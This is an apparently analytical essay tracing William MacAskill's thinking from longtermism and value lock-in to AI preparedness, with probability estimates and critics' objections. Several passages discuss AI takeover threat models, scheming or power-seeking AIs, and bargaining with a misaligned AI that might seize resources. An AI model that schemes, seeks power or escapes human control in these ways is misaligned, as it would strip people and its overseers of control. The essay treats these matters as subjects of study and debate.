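The paper and the book are consistent, since a century can be unusually influential without being the most influential of all. The distinction matters for donors, because those who expect better opportunities later have a reason to wait. In 2022 MacAskill leaned toward waiting, writing that he felt more positive about building a movement that could act in a few decades than about acting immediately, for example on AI policies that would matter only if AGI came soon.

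### Bad rulers or rogue machines

In a lock-in of human values, the danger is that AI serves owners with bad aims, whereas in a takeover the AI pursues goals that nobody chose. MacAskill counts both as trajectory changes rather than extinction, because AIs that seized power would carry on a civilisation of their own. He told 80,000 Hours that a takeover would have about a 50 per cent chance of involving killing people rather than only disempowering them.

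He gives his probabilities in a long footnote, where he warns of "extraordinary amounts of uncertainty" and expects to have changed several of the numbers by the time the book comes out:

- AI takeover this century: about 3 per cent.
- Value lock-in this century: more than 10 per cent.
- Value lock-in at any time, provided civilisation lasts that long: more than 80 per cent.
- The end of civilisation this century from other causes: between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

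The 3 per cent is thirty times the minimum that he and Greaves had assumed for an AI catastrophe, so he was not playing down AI. But he writes that he is much more concerned about bad human values than about takeover. In the interview he said he was more likely to die of cancer, at about 20 per cent, than to be killed by an AI. He also doubted that reducing these risks would be the best cause for somebody who cared only about the next hundred years. So on his 2022 numbers, the case for putting AI first still depended on longtermism.

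His concern with values also changes how he assesses other dangers. Longtermists usually ask whether a nuclear war would lead to human extinction. MacAskill points out that it could also destroy most of the world's liberal democracies, and he guesses that liberal democracy would have roughly even odds of predominating again after a recovery. He thinks this could matter more in the long run than the risk of extinction.

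The forecaster Eli Lifland objected that MacAskill's 3 per cent was far too low. He put the figure at 35 per cent by adapting a six-step argument from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He gave an 80 per cent chance that AI capable of overpowering humanity would be feasible by 2100, 85 per cent that there would be strong incentives to build it, and 75 per cent that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive. He then gave a 90 per cent chance that some of these systems would seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage, 80 per cent that humanity would permanently lose control, and 95 per cent that this would be a catastrophe for the long-term future. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives about 35 per cent.

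Lifland also added MacAskill's 3 per cent estimate for AI takeover to his 30 per cent estimate for much faster economic growth, and inferred that MacAskill gave AI only about a 33 per cent chance of transforming the world this century. Dividing each man's takeover estimate by his estimate for transformative AI shows where they disagree.

| By 2100 | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | 33% (inferred) | 80% |
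| AI takeover | 3% | 35% |
| Takeover, if transformative AI arrives | 9% | 44% |

They differ more about how dangerous such AI would be than about whether it will arrive. Lifland thought his estimate of the danger could end up anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent. A group of forecasters he belonged to settled on 25 per cent, and Carlsmith had moved from 5 per cent to more than 10. MacAskill's estimate is lower than any of these, though all of them are judgements. He has continued to put more weight on other dangers. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he expects most of this century's lasting effect on the future's value to come from something other than extinction or AI takeover.

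Piper argues that if developers can't determine what goals an AI ends up with, those goals may have little in common with anyone's values, and improving human values now would do little for the far future. The priority would then be learning how to control AI at all. MacAskill's programme makes most sense if that problem is solved, or if values become fixed in some other way.

### Would the values last?

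Hanson agrees with most of the book but thinks MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with fixed values takes over the world and forbids change. In the other, nobody is in charge, and competition gradually makes the "fittest" values the most common. MacAskill's most dramatic predictions concern the takeover, but many of his proposed remedies are meant to restrain competition.

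Hanson also denies that immortality would keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values change, and old software stops working properly unless people maintain it. He also denies that immortality brings power, since it is easy to imagine a world of many competing immortals. Hanson thinks only one scenario in the book could produce permanent rule, in which an AI very quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, and he considers it unlikely.

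MacAskill's claim is broader than this. The book allows for a slower transition and for many AIs taking power together, and his 80 per cent figure doesn't depend on a single set of values becoming dominant. An AI could also check its copies against the original, which a firm can't do with its employees. But this would preserve the AI's values only if somebody knew how to keep its goals stable as it learned and improved. People could therefore lock in values they chose only if they had the control over AI that Piper doubts they will have.

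Hanson's objection to the remedies is harder to answer. A long reflection would need an authority strong enough to stop countries from racing ahead, and MacAskill suggests that international rules might even prevent any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that an authority with such powers could impose permanent values. MacAskill recognises part of this difficulty in what he calls the "lock-in paradox", that some institutions must become permanent to keep everything else open. But Hanson complains that MacAskill never considers the risk his own safeguards would create.

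The philosopher Schliesser doubts that society is as malleable as MacAskill's image of molten glass implies. He notes that MacAskill offers no measure of malleability and elsewhere writes of a "single global culture", which sounds more like a society that has already begun to harden. Schliesser also argues that China had so many schools of thought partly because no empire controlled it. If so, people who want values to stay open should study the institutions that prevent empires instead of treating technology as the main cause of rigidity. Writing, for example, helped some ideas last for thousands of years but also led to a great many new ones.

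His further claim, that lock-in would require something close to world peace, is weaker. It comes from a paper MacAskill cites, in which most of the world's major powers agree to set up a permanent institution. In the book, MacAskill names conquest as perhaps the most likely way for one value system to dominate, and in a footnote he links most of the risk to hot or cold war between great powers.

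Schliesser (2023) objects in a later post, *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, that longtermists presume to legislate for humanity without its consent. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had in mind the abolitionists' methods, such as writing books and making arguments, which he doesn't regard as hostile. In a passage Schliesser quotes, MacAskill also says that removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be better than steering lock-in towards good values. If everyone knew that nobody could lock in the world's values, countries would have less reason to race for AGI and neglect precautions against a takeover. Schliesser accepts that these intentions are good, but says that MacAskill pays too little attention to people who would reject his aims as well as his methods.

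### The missing odds

Piper agrees with MacAskill that the far future matters enormously but has a more basic objection to the book's evidence. The book shows that people have sometimes changed history for centuries, but Piper wants to know how many others tried and failed, or founded institutions that later abandoned their values. The lesson of the PlayPump was that clever plans often don't work and that finding out takes patient research. After more than a decade, GiveWell had only slightly narrowed its uncertainty about the value of deworming. Piper finds that the book, by contrast, often shows only that lasting influence is possible.

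MacAskill's footnote gives the odds that lock-in will happen, but not the odds that any particular campaign would improve the values that get locked in. The 2021 paper at least included a guess at what $1 billion would achieve.

When 80,000 Hours asked MacAskill about the lack of feedback, he called it "a great objection" but replied that it applies to everyone, since trials of bednets don't show their long-run effects either. He added that people who reason carefully about a goal are more likely to advance it than to set it back. This is a fair reply to someone who claims to know that bednets are better for the far future, but not to a donor who prefers a benefit that researchers can confirm. It also leaves unclear how much more likely than chance longtermists are to succeed.

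MacAskill's own example of a mistake is John Stuart Mill's proposal that Britain leave coal in the ground for later generations. Mill's contemporaries had greatly underestimated the reserves, and MacAskill thinks that following Mill's advice might have slowed the Industrial Revolution and done harm. He suspects that people in a hundred years may see today's concern with AI as a similar mistake. He therefore favours projects that look good from many points of view, even if a simple expected-value calculation ranks something else higher. His favourite example is clean energy, because it slows climate change, reduces deadly air pollution and energy poverty, and would leave coal for survivors who had to rebuild after a collapse.

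## MacAskill's work on AI since 2022 and the dispute over his change of focus

In 2022 MacAskill still leaned towards building a movement that could act in a few decades. By 2025 he was working only on advanced AI, which he thought might match human abilities within a few years. According to his website, he was an associate professor at Oxford until 2024 and has since co-founded Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress. He calls his subject "AGI preparedness", which includes the danger of AI takeover but also the governance of outer space, the rights of AIs and the values people should give them.

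### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in under a decade, starting soon after AI systems can do as much research as all human scientists combined. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI's abilities that could happen once AI does the work of improving AI.

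Their argument starts from trends in early 2025, when the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year and the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let developers run 25 times as many equally able AIs each year. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, roughly 600 times more slowly.

More researchers don't bring proportionally more progress, because they duplicate one another's work and because the easiest discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with a standard model from growth economics:

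growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^0.75 ÷ (level of technology)^2.4

For technology to advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 per cent, because discoveries get harder as technology improves. Together, the jump and the faster growth amount to about a 620-fold increase over a decade. In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs have stopped growing and AI research doesn't set off a self-reinforcing loop, yet research effort still grows fivefold a year. That is a ten-million-fold increase in a decade, enough for more than three hundred years of progress at today's pace.

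Laboratories, factories and drug trials can't speed up so easily. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics and computer science need few experiments, and that AI could do millions of years' worth of thinking to choose the best experiments. They guess that physical limits raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, which the conservative scenario exceeds a thousand times. But in a footnote they try a harsher model, in which a growing share of the remaining work consists of experiments that researchers must do one after another. In that model, the ten-million-fold increase raises technological growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year, only a little above the tenfold target. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear" once discoveries also get harder to find. The conclusion therefore depends much more on how far thinking can replace experiments than on exactly how fast AI improves.

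"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates why speed matters by replaying the twentieth century at ten times its pace. At that pace, the Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the crisis, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he would prefer a slower intelligence explosion, and that economic growth of about 10 per cent a year seemed good to him.

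### Problems beyond takeover

MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with the many people who expect superintelligence and think that everything depends on whether its goals match human interests. On that view, humanity loses control if they don't match, and the AI can solve the remaining problems if they do. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some dangers would arrive before a trustworthy superintelligence did, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are possible only in advance.

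Concentrated power is the danger closest to what worried MacAskill in 2022. Even a dictator now needs soldiers and officials, who can desert. An automated army that followed every order would remove that check, and the ruler could keep it loyal by replacing its AIs with fresh copies of the originals. MacAskill and Moorhouse also list a world government among the possible causes of value lock-in, which partly answers Hanson's complaint about the 2022 book.

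New weapons and the race for resources in space would create other problems. One insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so a country or company that claimed the solar system's resources first could dominate all others without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to agree on rules for space before anyone can do this, and to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries.

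The paper contains less about what a good outcome would be. MacAskill admitted to 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like. His later answer is "viatopia", which he describes in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, as a society on track to a great future without yet knowing what that future is. People in this society share power and resources fairly and use AI advice to work out what to do next. Viatopia has the same purpose as the long reflection he proposed in 2022, with AI now helping people to think.

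### Bargaining with AIs

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill compares choosing an AI's character to choosing the personality of the world's entire workforce. He expects AIs to advise heads of state, run armies and guide people through moral dilemmas, while a few people at a few companies decide how they behave. He favours an AI somewhere between a tool that obeys every order and an agent with wholly independent aims. Such an AI might help a person who asks for moral advice to reflect on her own values, but it wouldn't tell her that Kant's moral theory was right.

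An AI with no aims of its own might be safer, since it would have no reason to seek power and any scheming would be an obvious warning. MacAskill calls this a great argument but isn't sure it works. One worry is that an AI trained on human writing, nearly all of it by people with goals, will pick up some goal anyway, in which case developers should choose a benign one. Another is that training an AI to be totally obedient could also give it the other traits of an obedient henchman. In a similar case, researchers found that models trained to write insecure code also began to praise Hitler. MacAskill thinks only experiments can settle the matter.

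A second safeguard would work even if an AI acquired bad goals. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose training AIs so that each extra unit of resources matters less to them than the one before. Such an AI would take a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. MacAskill had assumed the same pattern in people when he argued that a dollar does more for a poor farmer than for an American worker.

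Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, if it isn't risk-averse, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying. Giving up that much would be terrible for them and would put the AI in a position to seize the rest, and the AI might not believe the offer anyway. A risk-averse AI could settle for much less, depending on how risk-averse it is. If it valued resources by their square root, it would choose the $40, but it would still demand more than a quarter of the universe. Modest offers are enough only if extra resources lose nearly all their value to the AI long before it owns a quarter of the universe.

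Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes offering a scheming model money or computing power in return for honest work or for turning itself in. MacAskill also hopes such deals would give researchers evidence of misalignment. A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* doubts that this evidence would persuade many people, since a failed takeover would alarm them far more than a deal followed by complicated laboratory results. The commenter also suspects that companies would keep adjusting a model that had accepted such a deal rather than deploy it.

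An AI can be paid only if it can own something, so MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss whether AIs should have rights to wages, property and contracts. These rights might make rebellion less attractive, and they might be owed to AIs anyway if AIs have moral standing. They could also put AIs in a stronger position to take control. Voting rights would pose a harder problem, because an AI could win an election by copying itself.

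In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast episode with his colleague Mia Taylor, MacAskill discusses paying for AI labour during an intelligence explosion and why wealthy donors should consider letting others direct much of their giving. Part of his reasoning, which he set out a year earlier, is that once AI can do a job as well as a person, a charity can buy as much of that labour as it can afford, without having to recruit people or losing quality as it grows.

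### How soon and how dangerous

MacAskill told Mounk that he expects powerful AI to take longer than the few years people at AI companies predict. He pointed to forecasters with good records, whose estimates suggest that AI will match or exceed people at essentially all cognitive tasks in the early 2030s. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) saw a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI would not arrive within ten years, and he planned to reconsider his own focus after five years.

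He also told Mounk that the risk of losing control to misaligned AI, with mass violence or mass harm to people, was between 1 and 10 per cent. His 2022 estimate of 3 per cent falls within that range, but it also included bloodless takeovers. At the time he thought about half of takeovers would involve killing, so the comparable figure for 2022 is about 1.5 per cent. His estimate may therefore not have changed, or it may have risen several times over. He still considers himself an optimist among people who work on the problem, many of whom put the risk at around one in three.

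This optimism helps explain his choice of projects. He accepts that someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely could find his case for working on other problems weak, because preventing takeover would matter more than anything else. But he adds that several people with much higher estimates of the risk agree with him to varying degrees.

### His values

MacAskill's critics disagree about what changed when his focus moved from bednets to superintelligence. It could have been his values, his beliefs about the world or the evidence he was willing to accept.

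In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary traces longtermism's faults to values that effective altruism held from the start. She argues that both judge actions by adding up well-being from a detached standpoint. Longtermism extends the sum to people who may never exist, and counts each additional life as a gain if it goes well enough. In Crary's view, nobody can recognise injustice from that standpoint, because doing so requires knowing how particular institutions came to oppress particular groups. She concludes that the method favours single measures such as health programmes over movements that would change those institutions, and that wealthy donors like it for that reason.

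If Crary is right, *Doing Good Better* was already mistaken, and MacAskill had no sound standard to abandon. Defenders of effective altruism reply that it can in principle assess social movements, and Laura Brown's plan to redirect public spending shows that the 2015 book did consider politics. The 2025 paper is largely about who will hold power. But its proposals mostly protect liberal democracy from something worse, while Crary wants deep changes to the existing economic order.

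Crary's main example is climate change. She says MacAskill's 2022 book considers only remedies that fit present economic arrangements, and ranks climate change below AI and engineered diseases because it is less likely to end humanity. MacAskill gives another reason in his conversation with Mounk. He says climate philanthropy comes to about $10 billion a year and AI receives perhaps a thirtieth or a hundredth as much. Neglectedness was also one of his tests in 2015. This reason doesn't answer Crary's complaint that he treats the people climate change is already killing as a lower priority.

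Crary also draws on Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism who wrote the 2021 essay *Against Longtermism*. Torres stresses that if extinction would mean the loss of trillions of future lives, preventing it could seem to justify almost anything, including the deaths of millions. Crary adds that even longtermists who oppose violence offer too few safeguards against this reasoning. The exception that MacAskill and Greaves make for serious moral constraints is a real safeguard, but it has to rest on something other than adding up future lives. Their point that a less brutal route nearly always exists is weaker, since it gives no protection when there is no such route.

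MacAskill says that he has not switched from effective altruism to AI. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he writes that he is applying the same principles to a changed world. He also thinks that longtermism now makes little difference to the case for working on AI, provided that a person has ordinary concern for future generations. The 2025 paper defines its "grand challenges" so that they can matter to someone who cares only about the next few decades. He told Mounk that reducing the largest risks might do as much good for people alive today as bednets, though with less certainty. His case for AI therefore depends less on concern for the distant future than it did in 2022, when he doubted that reducing such risks was the best cause for someone who cared only about the next hundred years.

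### His beliefs about the world

In 2012 and 2013, MacAskill attended seminars on Nick Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. He told 80,000 Hours that they frustrated him because he thought the subject was far-fetched and would have little impact. He now says he was wrong, because the ideas shaped the whole later debate about AI.

He also changed how he makes forecasts. He had used the "outside view" to argue against the idea that we live at the most influential time, reasoning that most centuries aren't exceptional and that technological progress had been steady for a hundred years. The "inside view" starts from the causes at work in a particular case. In February 2020, for example, there were few coronavirus cases, but their growth rate showed that the world was about to change. MacAskill says he has informally compared the two approaches since 2017, and that people he knows who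 took the inside view were better at forecasting the pandemic, solar power and AI.

Another reason he expects rapid progress soon is that investment in AI is rising from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If the surge doesn't produce better-than-human AI, he thinks the chance of developing it in any given year will then fall considerably.

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, draws a different conclusion. In a 2021 essay that Crary quotes, Singer argues that helping people escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything else to improve the future if this is a decisive moment, and is worthwhile even if it isn't. MacAskill liked clean energy for similar reasons. But Singer's argument is weaker if a few decisions about AI in the next decade will settle who holds power for centuries, because education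 would take effect too slowly. They therefore disagree partly about forecasts. MacAskill acknowledged in 2025 that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, did not share many of his views.

A commenter on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argued that even if new causes are important, people who move to them lose much of the value of skills they spent years building. MacAskill replied that the next two decades will probably bring more change than the last two centuries, so it would be surprising if the best priorities before that change were still the best after it.

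### His standard of evidence

MacAskill concedes to Mounk that work on catastrophic risks means "no longer looking under the streetlight for reliable evidence" and relying instead on best guesses and whatever evidence there is. Srinivasan had warned in 2015 that calculations become less useful as their inputs become less certain. MacAskill never relied on trials alone, as the £8 million estimate for Laura Brown shows. But his work in 2015 included charities with measured results alongside the long shots, and his present work does not.

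The evidence about AI has improved since 2017, when there was little beyond general arguments. By 2025 researchers were measuring the growth of computing power, the falling cost of running models and the length of the tasks that AIs could finish. These measurements support MacAskill's claim that the problem is large and urgent, but they are weak evidence about whether a particular project will help. He and Greaves had no data for their estimate of what a billion dollars would achieve, and a forecast of rapid progress doesn't provide any. Nobody has shown that rules for space or a better AI character would improve the outcome by a given amount, and MacAskill expects that some of the causes he recommends may achieve nothing.

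MacAskill is encouraged by the early work on misaligned AI, which looked speculative but became very influential, though that influence doesn't show that the work was beneficial. People discovered the PlayPump's failings by visiting villages, but there is no comparable way to check whether the early AI work made a catastrophe less likely.

His move to the inside view raises a related difficulty. The inside view can detect a change that past averages would miss, but a persuasive story can mislead people who find it exciting. When his interviewer raised this danger, MacAskill agreed that it is why people use the outside view. He answered by citing the forecasting record of people in his own circle, though he wished he had tested it more formally. Anyone applying the lesson of Kremer's flip charts would also want to see the failed predictions. He is less strict about testing claims here than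 he used to be, but he still chooses between actions by their expected value.

### Money and candour

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX declared bankruptcy, and it emerged that its head, Sam Bankman-Fried, had defrauded its customers. MacAskill had introduced him to effective altruism and in 2012 had encouraged him to earn money to give away. MacAskill also advised the exchange's charitable Future Fund until the day before the bankruptcy filing. Crary reports that the fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which MacAskill advised. Crary also reports that some effective altruists had raised concerns about Bankman-Fried years earlier.

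Crary considers the fraud secondary. Her main inference is that longtermism attracts rich backers with the message that they can save the world without asking how they made their money. MacAskill told Mounk that his part in Bankman-Fried's story was "a matter of great shame". He blames the corrupting effect of success as well as Bankman-Fried's arrogance, and concludes that nobody should have great power without oversight, however good their character seems. He applies the same principle throughout his work on AI and concentrated power. The collapse counts against his judgement of people and institutions, but it doesn't show whether his arguments about the future are sound.

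Crary's concern about donors applies at least as strongly to AI companies. MacAskill wrote in a 2025 post that the rising value of AI shares would give hundreds of people large sums to donate, with billions of dollars likely to reach causes the movement supports. A commenter on the post listed the AI company Anthropic, "with ongoing EA influence", among the movement's successes. A movement that depends on AI wealth has a reason to be lenient toward AI companies. MacAskill's own proposals don't seem designed to protect the industry. He wants to slow the intelligence explosion, track advanced chips so that governments could enforce a treaty, and require companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable. He also warns that companies will profit from denying that AIs could be conscious. But the financial tie could still affect which projects get money.

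Another suspicion is that the movement draws people in with poverty and then steers them to AI. Crary observes that MacAskill defends the weaker form of longtermism to the public and the stronger one to academics. The interview with Mounk also begins with drowning children and GiveWell, and MacAskill ranks AI as the world's most serious problem only later. His own post gives the suspicion some support, since he writes that people who handle communications for effective altruism seem to want to play down its focus on AI.

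MacAskill thinks they are wrong to do so, and that worrying about the movement's image has made it less honest. He proposes that perhaps half of its public debate online should be about the transition to a world with AGI, and that at least 30 per cent of its teaching should cover causes other than global health, animal welfare, pandemics and AI safety. At the same time, he planned publicity for the anniversary edition of *Doing Good Better*, which has no chapter on AI. Readers who discovered him through that book might well be surprised by his current work, but he states his priorities openly and still recommends GiveWell to donors who want to help the very poor.
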